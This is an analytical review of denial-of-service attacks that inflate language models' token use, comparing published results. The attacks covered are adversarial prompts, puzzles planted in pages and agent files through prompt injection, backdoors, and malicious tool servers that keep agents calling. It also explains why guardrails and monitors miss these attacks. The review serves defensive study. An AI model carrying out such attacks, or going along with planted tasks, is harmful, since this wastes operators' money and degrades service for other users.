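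LoopLLM, a 2025 attack that Zhang and colleagues' survey places in the same group, also drives a model into repetitive loops, using measurements of how uncertain the model is about its next token. Engorgio, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, uses strings of unrelated words to lower the probability of the stop token, and it needs white-box access. When Liu and colleagues sent Engorgio prompts to ten newer models as an ordinary customer would, the responses averaged between 282 and 731 tokens, depending on the length of the prompt, while responses to simple factual questions averaged 1,158. In *Chatter Attack*'s tests, with access to the internals of three open reasoning models, Engorgio made answers to school arithmetic problems 1.3 to 3.4 times as long. Engorgio isn't a serious threat to a commercial service, because it needs the model's internals and still achieves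 so little on newer models.

### Reasoning that looks like honest effort

ReasoningBomb avoids both odd prompts and odd output. Liu and colleagues trained a language model to write short puzzles that make other models reason for a long time. The training used the internals of an open model, but the finished puzzles work with only black-box access. The table below shows average output tokens, including reasoning, for a version whose prompts average 181 tokens.

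| Model | Simple factual questions | AIME 2024 problems | ReasoningBomb | Factor over factual questions | Factor over AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 | 62 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 | 28 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 | 27 | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 (no separate reasoning) | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 | 56 | 0.8 |
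| Average of all ten models | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 | 16 | 1.6 |

The headline figure in *ReasoningBomb* is "6–7×" the output of harmless queries, which the team gets by averaging the factual questions with a set of trick questions. Against competition mathematics the average factor is only 1.6, and Kimi K2 wrote less for the attack than for the competition. Puzzles from a language model without any special training produced 13,904 tokens on average, three-quarters of ReasoningBomb's figure. Most of the exposure therefore comes from selling long reasoning at all, and anyone with a book of hard problems can use it. (The paper also gives a ratio of 287, but this divides output tokens by input tokens. By that measure the competition problems score 97.)

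The training mainly gives the attacker a large supply of puzzles that pass for ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues tested two filters on an open model, Qwen3-32B, one that examined the prompt and one that examined the first 2,000 tokens of the response. Together the filters caught every Engorgio prompt but only 1.6% of the ReasoningBomb prompts. They also flagged 1.1% of genuine competition problems, so they could hardly distinguish those problems from ReasoningBomb's puzzles. The puzzles are hard to detect because they are difficult problems that the model does reason about.

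*Chatter Attack* exploits a different weakness by adding a short prefix to a legitimate question. The prefix makes the model start by doubting its approach and then keep returning to that doubt. The best-known result, responses 31.5 times as long, comes from white-box access to a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. On school arithmetic, the average response grew from 424 to 13,346 tokens, with a cap of 16,384. A black-box version lengthened the same model's responses by a factor of 18.5. The white-box attack had less effect on QwQ-32B (a factor of 3.3), which is larger and already wrote longer answers, and on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b (7.8).

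The results on commercial services were more modest. The team reused prefixes from open models on two services, and the average response to the arithmetic problems grew from 363 to 798 tokens on OpenAI's o3 and from 854 to 1,060 on DeepSeek-R1. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, they used the black-box version:

| Task for DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Tokens without attack | Tokens under attack | Factor |
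|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 240 | 2,860 | 11.9 |
| Work in a computer terminal (Terminal Bench 2.0) | 5,980 | 15,316 | 2.6 |
| Expert-level academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 3,267 | 10,577 | 3.2 |
| Professional tasks (GDPval) | 1,888 | 5,703 | 3.0 |

This is the best evidence that such attacks still work on a large model from 2026. As with ReasoningBomb, the factor is high when the task is easy and falls to about 3 when the task already takes a lot of work. The number of extra tokens varies less, from around 2,600 on the arithmetic to between 3,800 and 9,300 on the harder tasks. Since the added cost depends on the extra tokens, the attack on arithmetic adds the least cost even though it has the largest factor.

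A Chatter prefix looks like a jumble of unrelated words and would make anyone who saw it suspicious. The response looks more normal. It keeps repeating the same points in new words, so a detector that compares wording misses almost all of the repetition. A user would probably notice the wrong or missing answers. The small DeepSeek model's accuracy on harder school mathematics fell from 92.5% to 16.4%, mostly because it reached the cap before it gave an answer. On o3, where the responses only doubled in length, accuracy on arithmetic stayed the same. Instructing the model to be brief cut the 13,346 tokens to between 5,088 and 7,809, which is still at least 12 times the normal length, and reduced accuracy further.

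### What other customers would notice

The most alarming figures in *ThinkTrap*, a fall in throughput to 1% of normal and responses up to 100 times slower, come from servers that the team or its university controlled. Li and colleagues sent commercial services only small numbers of queries and never tried to slow them down, which would have harmed real customers. They informed all the providers in October 2025. *ReasoningBomb* and *Chatter Attack* also used private machines to measure the effect on other users.

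| Study | Server and model | Attack traffic | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ThinkTrap* | Four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, 8 billion parameters | 10 prompts a minute | Memory ran out after about 80 prompts and many requests failed |
| *ReasoningBomb* | Eight Nvidia A100 cards, one request at a time | 10% of requests | Ordinary requests completed per minute fell from 8.5 to 4.3 |
| *Chatter Attack* | One Nvidia A800 card, 7 billion parameters | 10% of about 20 requests a minute | Wait for the first token rose from 22 to 40 milliseconds, and writing speed fell from 79 to 60 tokens per second |

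The three results differ mainly because the servers had different amounts of spare capacity. The RTX 2080 Ti is an old gaming card. Li and colleagues found that their server still slowed down markedly when they capped every response at 256 tokens, and stayed stable only with a cap of 128. Ten 256-token responses a minute amount to about 43 tokens per second. Ten harmless users each asking for a long paragraph every minute would also have overloaded the server, so its collapse is weak evidence of what would happen in a commercial data centre.

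Liu and colleagues used better hardware but let each request occupy all eight cards until it finished, whereas commercial systems normally process many requests together. In a strict queue, one long response delays every request behind it. With a cap of 32,000 tokens, attackers who sent 1% of the requests took up 20.7% of the computing time. At 10% of requests, they took up 64.3%, and ordinary throughput fell by half. With a cap of 4,000 tokens, attackers who sent 10% of the requests took up 27.4% of the time, and ordinary throughput fell by 28.5%. Part of that loss came from attack requests replacing a tenth of the ordinary ones rather than from long reasoning.

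The Chatter server is closest of the three to current practice because it ran software that handles many requests at once. The number of requests in progress rose from 2 to 17, which is a real burden on the operator. But a user wouldn't notice an extra 18 milliseconds, and 60 tokens per second is faster than people read. A large provider spreads its load over thousands of chips, so one account sending ten requests a minute would presumably have no visible effect on anyone else. An attacker would need many accounts, or a victim that runs its own model on a few cards, such as a university or a small company.

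Li and colleagues also tried two defences on a stronger server with eight Huawei Ascend 910B chips, running a 70-billion-parameter model. With a repetition detector, the service still broke down after tens of attack prompts. The other defence gave each request 1,024 tokens at a time and then sent it to the back of the queue. This kept the service running under attack from a single user, since short requests no longer waited for long ones. Legitimate users with long tasks had to wait through the same interruptions, and the team expects the queue to clog again if several users attack at once.

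### Images that make a model talk

Many language models also accept pictures, and an attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the model describes it at great length. The usual point of comparison is Verbose Images, an attack from 2024. In the tests in *LingoLoop Attack* (2025), Verbose Images raised the output of InstructBLIP, an early model for describing images, from 86 to 332 tokens on everyday photographs. The energy per picture rose from 429 to 1,242 joules, and the time from 4.9 to 17.8 seconds. On a second set of photographs, the output grew from 73 to 452 tokens. Random noise of the same kind made no difference, so the change has to be calculated. These factors of 4 to 6 are far above what sponge images achieved against classifiers, although 452 tokens is still a short text. LingoLoop itself is meant to make the description loop endlessly, and its main tests also used small open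 models, with at most about 8 billion parameters. *Energy-Latency Manipulation of Multi-modal Large Language Models via Verbose Samples* (2024) extended the Verbose Images method to video. Its altered images and videos also lengthened the output of models whose internals the attacker hadn't seen, but by less.

### Models trained to overrun

The attacks described so far need a hostile input each time. An attacker who can influence training can instead build the weakness into the model, much as sponge poisoning does with image classifiers. A language model learns when to stop from its training examples. Hammouri and colleagues found that a basic model, trained only to continue text, falls into a loop after almost any repeated word. Further training on questions and answers teaches it to finish a response. Whoever supplies those examples therefore has some control over how long its responses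 are. ThinkTrap's success across models with shared training data is consistent with this.

*Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks against Large Language Models* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which altered training leaves the model open to prompts that cause very long output. BadReasoner and BadThink, both from 2025, do something similar to reasoning models with a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. The survey by Zhang and colleagues classes both backdoor attacks as overthinking, not drift.

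A backdoor is well suited to keeping a model writing because the model is supposed to behave normally when the trigger is absent, so a company that tests it on ordinary questions would see normal accuracy and normal bills. If the trigger is a common phrase, customers might set it off by accident, and the added cost would look like the ordinary variation of a reasoning model. Planting a backdoor is harder than sending a query, because the attacker must first get examples into somebody's training data or persuade people to use a tampered model. But the attacker doesn't have to search for a new prompt for each model, and a filter that looks for strange prompts won't catch a trigger that is an ordinary word. A cap on output length works against a backdoor the same way it does against a hostile query, because software outside the model enforces it.

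## OverThink, planted puzzles that inflate a model's reasoning

Reasoning models spend many tokens on easy questions even when nobody is attacking them. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, asked several models for the sum of 2 and 3. The reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as conventional models to reach the same answer. One of them, QwQ-32B-Preview, had the answer after 39 tokens but then produced twelve more solutions, including conversions into binary and Roman numerals, and used 901 tokens in all. The OverThink attack exploits this tendency, so its effect has to be compared with the tokens that models waste without an attack.

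### Overthinking without an attacker

Chen and colleagues also gave QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 school and competition math problems. When a model solved a problem, its first solution was correct in more than 92% of cases, and later solutions often repeated earlier ones. Both models gave more solutions to easy competition problems than to hard ones, although the hard ones took more tokens in total.

*OptimalThinkingBench* (Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 1,460 easy questions, such as how many centimetres long a one-metre steel rod is, and on hard puzzles and competition problems. The table shows some of the results.

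| Model | Reasoning tokens per easy question | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1% | 57.9% |
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,632 | 98.3% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning switched off | 0 | 96.9% | 18.9% |
| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 95.7% | 42.9% |

Magistral used 21 times as many tokens as GPT-OSS-120B on the same questions, so developers seem to have considerable control over how long their models reason. Results on the easy questions understate how useful reasoning is, because the team kept a general question only if a model without reasoning had answered it correctly in all eight attempts. On the hard problems, reasoning tripled Qwen3's accuracy.

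The benefit also varies between these extremes. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts*, Zhang, Mohananey and colleagues (2025) compared 14 models and found that reasoning made responses to simple questions five to twenty times slower, with little or no gain in accuracy. On first-grade word problems, Qwen3-235B wrote 47 words without reasoning and 320 with it, and its accuracy rose from 97% to 100%. On harder school problems, reasoning lengthened the response from 118 to 1,022 words and raised accuracy from 75% to 92%. On the hardest of five levels of date calculations, the model wrote 3,336 words instead of 324 and got 45% right instead of 9%. The researchers count most of the reasoning at that level as waste because accuracy stayed below half, but a customer who needs the answers might consider it worthwhile.

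One cause may be that expressions of doubt encourage more doubt. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 6,023 responses from a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Words such as "wait", "hmm" and "however", which often begin another round of checking, appeared an average of 106 times per response. When the team inserted a single "wait" into responses that had none, the probability of another rose about a hundredfold over the next 20 positions. This resembles the way a repeated sentence makes further repetition more likely.

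Wrong responses contained twice as many of these words as correct ones, but that doesn't prove doubt causes errors, since a hard problem can produce both. Blocking the words, which tests their effect more directly, saved about 1,000 tokens per response on competition mathematics and left accuracy nearly unchanged. However, the model was small and may not be typical.

### How a planted puzzle works

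OverThink first appeared in February 2025, and a revised version followed in 2026. The attacker puts an innocent-looking but laborious problem in a web page, file or image that someone else's system will read. When a user later asks that system an ordinary question, the system adds that content to the prompt. Language models don't reliably distinguish material they should read from instructions they should follow, a weakness exploited by "prompt injection". The model works on the planted problem as well as the user's question, and in a successful attack it answers only the question.

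In one of the team's examples, the user asked what year a human first landed on Mars. The model used 384 tokens with the ordinary page and 10,624 with the altered one. Both times it correctly replied that nobody has landed there.

A user who gets a correct answer has little reason to suspect an attack. OpenAI's customers can't see the model's reasoning, and a longer wait could have many causes. Some developers do show the reasoning, but few people read it when the answer looks right. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, users could see that model's reasoning when it came out in February 2025. Anyone who read it during an attack would have found the model solving an unrelated problem.

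Flat-rate subscriptions remove another warning sign, because users aren't charged for each question. Anthropic included Claude Fable 5 in most subscriptions at no extra cost for about two weeks after its launch in June 2026, while developers paid for each token. During those weeks, a planted puzzle might at most have made a subscriber reach a usage limit sooner. A company that pays by the token can see the count for each call, but a few thousand extra reasoning tokens are well within the normal range.

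According to OverThink, a model reasons longest when it can check its steps, because a failed check sends it back to try again. This would explain why the problems that waste the most tokens are not simply the ones people find hardest. A long task made of many small steps, such as a Sudoku, gives the model many chances to check and retry. If it can't tell whether a step is right, it has no reason to go back and may settle for an answer early. In one recorded case, a model concluded the solution would take too long, assumed the results agreed, and moved on.

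Zhang and colleagues' date calculations partly fit this explanation. Qwen3's reasoning roughly quadrupled in length between the second and third levels of difficulty, as accuracy fell from 98% to 53%. It grew by only about a third between the third and fifth levels. But difficulty still matters while the model can make progress. DeepSeek-R1 used far more tokens on the competition problems in *ReasoningBomb* than on most of OverThink's puzzles.

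### Results on nine models

The team's largest test covered nine models and three collections of questions. The team used 100 factual questions from FreshQA, which it paired with long Wikipedia pages, and 100 questions from SQuAD about short passages of around 120 tokens. It also used 150 questions from MuSR about invented stories of about 900 tokens. For these, the model has to name a murderer, work out where someone would look for an object, or assign people to jobs.

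The planted text was generic, meaning the team wrote it without knowing the page or the question. For most models it added about 330 tokens to the input. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens under attack, with the amplification factor in brackets. For MuSR, it gives the range of factors across the three kinds of story.

| Model | FreshQA | SQuAD | MuSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 7,150 (13) | 7,440 (46) | 6 to 10 |
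| o3-mini | 2,180 (4) | 4,900 (35) | 5 to 8 |
| o4-mini | 3,680 (9) | 3,310 (36) | 5 to 12 |
| GPT-5 | 3,610 (6) | 2,940 (20) | 5 to 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3,190 (6) | 4,450 (20) | 1 to 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 5,820 (13) | 6,120 (39) | 3 to 6 |
| Claude 3.7 | 1,710 (5) | 2,870 (20) | 3 |
| Grok | 10,590 (11) | 11,730 (27) | 7 to 11 |
| Mistral | 3,600 (3) | 3,490 (13) | 3 to 5 |

The team's headline figures of 13, 46 and 12 are the highest in each column. (For o4-mini, the paper seems to have swapped the token counts without an attack for FreshQA and SQuAD, since the printed factors only make sense the other way round.)

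The factor of 46 reflects SQuAD's low baseline more than the strength of the attack. Without the planted text, o1 used only 160 reasoning tokens on a SQuAD question, compared with 570 on FreshQA and 1,300 on a murder mystery. The attack added between about 6,400 and 7,300 tokens on every task, because the model solved much the same puzzle each time. As with *Chatter Attack*, the number of extra tokens is a better guide to the cost than the factor. For GPT-5 on FreshQA, the attack added about 3,050 tokens, slightly fewer than Magistral uses on a trivial question without an attack.

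Accuracy mostly stayed about the same. On FreshQA, it rose from 91% to 95% for o1 and fell from 84% to 80% for GPT-5, but with 100 questions these changes could be due to chance. Some drops were larger, such as from 80% to 66% for Claude 3.7 on murder mysteries and from 100% to 90% for Grok on SQuAD. The models' answers almost never mentioned the puzzle, though DeepSeek-R1's sometimes did on MuSR.

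A puzzle written to fit a particular page increased reasoning more. In a smaller test on FreshQA, the strongest version of this kind raised GPT-5's reasoning to 15,500 tokens. The team reports a 27.7-fold increase from 560 tokens without an attack, but their table gives 640, which would make the increase about 24-fold. GPT-5's accuracy stayed at 86%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 12,800 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 80% and more of its answers strayed from the question, so a user would have been more likely to notice the attack.

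An attacker doesn't need to know which model will read the page. Text prepared using o1 made DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12 times as long, slightly more than the 10.5 times from text prepared using DeepSeek-R1 itself. Text prepared using the smaller o1-mini made o1's reasoning only 2.9 times as long.

### CatAttack and the effect of a distracting sentence

Even an irrelevant sentence can make a model reason for longer. *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) describes CatAttack, which adds short, unrelated text, such as trivia, to a math problem. The attack is mainly meant to cause wrong answers. On 225 problems, it raised DeepSeek-R1's error rate from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems to ten. The higher figure includes every problem for which any of three added sentences led to a wrong answer. The most effective single sentence doubled the error rate,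 and one had no effect.

Longer responses were a side effect. The table shows how often a response exceeded a given multiple of its original length.

| Length of response | o3-mini | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1.5 times the original | 16.8% | 26.4% | 28.0% | 42.2% |
| More than twice | 6.0% | 9.9% | 16.2% | 32.5% |
| More than 4 times | 3.0% | 1.3% | 4.8% | 15.3% |

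Some of this increase is ordinary variation. When Chen and colleagues had QwQ answer each problem ten times, the longest correct responses averaged 2,259 tokens and the shortest 1,051. Response length can therefore double without any text added to the prompt, and CatAttack's effect on token use is probably smaller than the table suggests.

OverThink compares its attack with CatAttack on o1, using FreshQA questions. Reasoning rose from 920 tokens to 1,610 with CatAttack and to 13,500 with OverThink. The paper reports CatAttack's factor as 1.2, but its token counts give 1.75. ReasoningBomb hardly increased reasoning in this test, but its puzzles are meant to be the whole query, so planting them in a document puts them at a disadvantage. The large difference between CatAttack and OverThink makes sense because CatAttack only distracts the model, whereas OverThink gives it a second task.

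### Coding agents and pictures

The team also planted puzzles in files that coding agents read: skill files, program code, and README files, which introduce a software project. They tested three agents on small programming jobs, such as writing a card game, with 30 altered samples for each kind of file. Every finished program passed its tests, so the user would again have seen a correct result. The table gives average tokens per job.

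| Agent and model | Measure | No attack | README file | Code | Skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | Reasoning | 186 | 729 | 752 | 795 |
| | Output | 2,657 | 8,955 | 7,471 | 9,929 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.5) | Reasoning | 225 | 319 | 253 | 622 |
| | Output | 2,495 | 6,464 | 5,314 | 10,545 |
| OpenCode (Kimi K2.6) | Reasoning | 722 | 8,716 | 7,269 | 9,175 |
| | Output | 182 | 403 | 1,398 | 389 |

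The highest factor for reasoning in this table is 12.7, for OpenCode with a skill file. The paper's conclusion also gives 12.7, but the abstract gives "up to a 17x increase" for coding agents, which matches nothing in the table. One printed example reaches 45, though that is a single run.

The team concludes that Claude Code resists the attack better than the others, because its reasoning grew by a factor of at most 2.8. The output figures don't support this, since with an altered skill file Claude Code's output grew by a factor of 4.2 and Codex's by 3.7. The agents often wrote extra programs to solve the planted problem instead of reasoning through it, and customers pay for that text too. The table also leaves out input tokens, the main source of an agent's cost, so the bill could have risen by more or less than any of these factors.

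The image tests are weaker evidence. The team asked simple informational questions about 15 pictures of everyday subjects, such as fruit and animals, and about 15 versions with irrelevant details or an unusual artistic style. Reasoning rose by a factor of 2.7 for Kimi K2.6, 2.2 for GPT-5 and 1.5 for Claude Sonnet 5. The visible answers also became longer and differed somewhat from those for the original pictures. The increase may occur because a busier picture contains more to describe, and 15 pictures are too few to separate that from the effect of an attack.

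### Are newer models more vulnerable?

The team argues that models have become more vulnerable with each generation. On FreshQA, o3-mini, released in January 2025, used 2,180 reasoning tokens under attack, and GPT-5, released that August, used about 3,600. They call this a 1.3-fold increase, but it is about 1.7-fold. Among Anthropic's models, the figure rose from 1,710 for Claude 3.7 to 3,900 for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, which they correctly report as a 2.3-fold increase.

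The trend depends on the choice of models and questions. OpenAI's o1, which is older than o3-mini, used 7,150 tokens on the same questions, twice as many as GPT-5. On SQuAD, GPT-5 used fewer tokens under attack than o3-mini (2,940 compared with 4,900). The results show that newer models are still vulnerable, but not that they are becoming steadily more vulnerable. The comparison also doesn't account for how much the newer models reason without an attack.

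The team adds that newer models cost more per token. Their prices for OpenAI's models, $4.40 per million tokens for o3-mini and $10 for GPT-5, match the output prices in OpenAI's *Pricing*. They also conclude that Fable 5 costs more than 16 times as much as Claude 3.7, but they compare Fable 5's $50 with Claude 3.7's input price of $3. Anthropic charged $15 for Claude 3.7's output, including reasoning, so the correct factor is 3.3.

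With the corrected price, the reasoning for one attacked question cost about 2.6 cents on Claude 3.7 and 19.5 cents on Fable 5, or 7.6 times as much. With the team's prices, the ratio would be 38. Prices also fall. Fable 5.2, the version from November 2026, costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same calculation gives 43 cents for OpenAI's o1 and under 4 cents for its GPT-5.

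### Defences the team tested

The team tried three kinds of defence on MuSR stories. Guardrail models are separate programs that inspect a prompt for attacks or forbidden content. Filtering uses a language model, here GPT-4o, to remove anything in the document that is irrelevant to the user's question. Paraphrasing uses a model to rewrite the document before the main model reads it. The factors in the table are calculated from the team's token counts, and "fitted" means text written for the particular story.

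| Defence | Planted text | Reasoning tokens | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 1 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 6.9 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 5.6 | 0% |
| Filtering | Fitted | 450 | 0.8 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Fitted | 820 | 1.5 | 40% |

The three guardrails (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard) flagged nothing, so they did not lower costs. They check for forbidden content, strange strings and known tricks, and a planted puzzle contains none of these.

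Against the generic text, filtering hardly reduced reasoning, and the model got every question wrong, apparently because the filter kept the puzzle and discarded the story. An operator would soon notice, but the service would be useless in the meantime. Against the fitted text, filtering removed the extra reasoning but cut accuracy roughly in half, to 30%. That figure comes from the table and fits the team's later remark that accuracy fell by about half, though their discussion first gives it as 40%. An attacker who knows about the filter could use it to spoil answers instead of inflating reasoning.

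Paraphrasing worked better than the paper's summary suggests. OverThink calls the common defences "largely ineffective" and says the fitted text still substantially increased token use after paraphrasing. That increase was 280 tokens in the paper's table, and with the generic text the model used fewer tokens than it did without an attack. However, accuracy was 10 to 20 percentage points lower than normal, which is a real drawback.

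The accuracy figures are uncertain, however. They are all multiples of ten, so the test may have used as few as ten stories. A sample that small might also account for the rise in accuracy from 60% to 100% when the team added a puzzle and no defence, which is otherwise hard to explain.

Paraphrasing also costs the operator money on every document, harmless or not. Rewriting a FreshQA page of about 7,000 tokens would take roughly as many output tokens, more than the generic attack added for any of the nine models except Grok. Paraphrasing therefore saves money only if the rewriting model is much cheaper than the model it protects, or if attacks are common.

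### Defences the team only proposed

The planted problem leaves clear traces in the reasoning, so the team suggests using a small model or simple rules to monitor the reasoning for work unrelated to the user's question. The provider would usually have to do this monitoring, because businesses that use a model with hidden reasoning can't read that reasoning. The team also cites research in which models under pressure from their prompts wrote more cryptic reasoning. Nobody has yet tested whether an attacker could use such pressure to hide a planted puzzle from the monitor.

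Another proposal is to decide how much reasoning a question needs before the model answers it. Many services already offer an effort setting, and the team tested o1 at three levels. Under attack, it used 4,940 reasoning tokens at low effort, 7,310 at medium and 10,180 at high. Low effort used about half as many tokens as high effort, but still 14 times the normal amount. A fixed reasoning budget would set a firmer limit.

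If software sets the effort level automatically, a planted text could also make it choose a higher one. The team therefore wants the choice to depend only on the user's question, which the attacker doesn't control. This would work well for factual questions like those in FreshQA, but less well for a murder mystery, where the question is a few words long and all the difficulty is in the story.

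## A malicious tool server that prolongs an agent's work

A puzzle planted in a document makes the model reason for longer, within the cap on a single response. But a malicious tool server can add work every time the agent calls it. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built servers that lead an agent through a series of long calls and then return the correct result.

### How the attack gets round a response cap

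The attack begins when an agent calls the tool during an ordinary task. The server's responses present the job as unfinished, so that the agent calls the tool again, and make the agent write much more in each call than the job needs. Eventually the server returns the same result as the original server. The tool's name and functions stay the same, and the attacker doesn't change the user's request or the model.

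A response cap doesn't limit the number of calls, which the server can influence. Zhou and colleagues capped every response at 16,384 tokens, yet in one of their tests Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, averaged 81,830 output tokens per query, about as many as five responses of the maximum length. A lower cap would shorten each call, but the server could compensate by prompting more calls.

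### Tokens, energy and other users

The team tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Seed and GLM families. One was a Llama model retrained by DeepSeek. The simulated agent, based on the open-source framework Qwen-Agent, worked through 261 queries from ToolBench and 203 from BFCL, two benchmarks for tool use.

In the most extreme case, Mistral Large used 57,255 output tokens per BFCL query under attack instead of 87, an amplification factor of 658. Llama 3.3 produced 43% more tokens than that under attack, but its factor was only 315 because its baseline was higher, at 260 tokens. The smallest factor was about 65, for Seed-32B on ToolBench.

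Eighty-seven tokens are enough for a short tool call and a one-sentence answer. If an attack adds *E* tokens to a task that normally takes *b*, the amplification factor is

$$A = 1 + \frac{E}{b}$$

The attack on Mistral Large added 57,168 tokens. The same addition would multiply output by 58 for a task that normally takes 1,000 output tokens, by 12 for one that takes 5,000, and by 4 for one that takes 20,000. At the $22 per million output tokens that Park and colleagues paid for Claude Opus 5.5, the added tokens would cost $1.26 in every case.

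Zhou and colleagues count only output tokens and treat the extra input as a secondary cost. This is reasonable when the calls are few and long. If Llama's 81,830 tokens came from five equal calls, the model would also have re-read about 164,000 tokens of its earlier output. At Opus 5.5 prices, the output would cost $1.80 and the re-reading $0.38 with caching or $0.72 without. Re-reading would make up a larger share of the cost if the same output were spread over many shorter calls.

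The attack increased energy use by a factor of about 100 to 560. The largest increase was for Llama 3.3 on ToolBench, from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours. The graphics cards drew only 1.4 to 2.2 times as much power as before, so most of the increase came from the cards running much longer.

The attacks also filled 35 to 74% of the memory for the KV cache at their peak, whereas ordinary queries often used less than 1%. The team ran 25 queries at a time on eight Nvidia H200 data-centre cards, so at 74% usage, about nine more attacked queries would have filled the cache. A separate set of harmless requests ran at roughly half its normal speed during the attack. Twenty-five legitimate agents with equally long sessions would presumably have slowed the machine as much.

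The agents nearly always finished their tasks. On 96.2% of ToolBench queries, the attack worked on Llama 3.3 and the model still gave the correct answer. Without the attack, its success rate was 98.1%. But the tools returned fixed placeholder values instead of live data, so the agent only had to pass on what it received.

Zhou and colleagues also tried OverThink's planted puzzles on the same models. Llama 3.3 used 389 tokens with a puzzle, about one two-hundredth of what it used with the malicious server. That comparison favours the server, because Llama 3.3 isn't a reasoning model and so has no long reasoning for a puzzle to inflate. Seed-32B used 5,753 tokens per BFCL query with a puzzle and 90,298 with the server, about 16 times as many.

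### Defences and limits of the study

Filters that inspect text for signs of an attack missed the malicious servers. Monitors that review the agent's output or its sequence of steps flagged under 3% of cases. A progress report followed by a request for another call looks like normal tool use, and the final answer raises no suspicion.

Caps on tokens and tool calls limited the loss but did not stop the attack, since the server could still use up whatever the caps allowed. A cap can also end the run before the server releases the result. The tasks in this study needed only one call each, so a cap of two or three calls would have prevented most of the waste, but agents that do longer jobs need a much higher cap.

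The single-tool tasks probably made the attack easier, because an agent with several ways to get an answer might abandon a slow tool. A person watching a real agent might also interrupt it. The team dropped queries that often failed to trigger a tool call. It also tuned the server's wording for each combination of tool and model, so a real attacker would need a similar model to practise on.

None of the six models was a frontier commercial model, and all date from 2024 or 2025. They may follow a tool's instructions more readily than current commercial models, or less. The study shows that the method can multiply output several hundredfold on short tasks, but it does not estimate how often the attack would work on a commercial agent today.

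### Tools that send an agent in circles

A malicious server can also waste computation without careful tuning. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) added 14 simple tools to an agent's normal set. Some prompted repetition, some prompted further checks and revisions, and some prompted side tasks. Each call seemed reasonable by itself, but the tools kept sending the agent back to steps it had already completed.

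The team first tested a general-purpose agent that had 100 ordinary tools for each query. Its total token use rose by a factor of up to 14.59. The effects were larger on Qwen-Code, a working coding agent that had 44 ordinary tools. The table gives averages over seven programming problems. Its last column shows the median factor, calculated from the team's results for each problem.

| Model in Qwen-Code | Tokens, normal tools | Tokens, with the 14 added tools | Factor | Median factor |
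|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 | 343,900 | 10.9 | 12.8 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 | 6.5 million | 142.4 | 229.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 | 2.9 million | 22.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 | 1.5 million | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| GLM-4.6 | 334,300 | 33.8 million | 101.3 | 11.9 |

GLM-4.6's factor of 101 comes mainly from a few problems. One used 123 million tokens, over half the total for all seven, while the median problem used only 12 times the normal amount. The attack affected MiniMax-M2 much more consistently. On five of its seven problems, the attacked runs averaged about 8.1 million tokens and 3,000 seconds. The similarity across problems suggests that a limit in the test ended the runs. If so, a longer limit would have given a higher factor.

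These factors aren't comparable with those in *Beyond Max Tokens*, because Lee and colleagues count input as well as output. GLM-4.6's worst problem averaged about 123 million tokens in 1,923 seconds, or about 64,000 tokens per second. That is far more than a model can write, so nearly all of them must have been text that the model read again. At Opus 5.5 prices, 123 million input tokens would cost about $27 if all of them were read from the cache and $543 without caching.

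Unlike Zhou and colleagues' servers, these tools often made the agent's results worse. Some Qwen-Code runs used up their budget and produced nothing. In the general-purpose agent, Qwen3-Coder's accuracy on HumanEval, a test of short programming tasks, fell from 30.5% to 3.1%, and GLM-4.7's fell from 40.9% to 9.2%. The low starting scores suggest that the agent was already struggling with its 100 randomly chosen tools. On a set of science questions, most models kept nearly the same accuracy while using 2.5 to 10.8 times as many tokens, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would have missed the attack.

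Results on competition mathematics were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy fell from 60% to 23%, while GLM-4.7's rose from 40% to 60%. The attack is unlikely to improve a model's mathematics, so at least some of these changes are probably noise.

Adding ordinary tools did not weaken the effect. For GLM-4.7 on HumanEval, the factor rose from 7.6 with only the malicious tools to 14.6 with both kinds. Lee and colleagues suspect that ordinary calls between the malicious ones make the loop look less regular and delay the agent's decision to stop.

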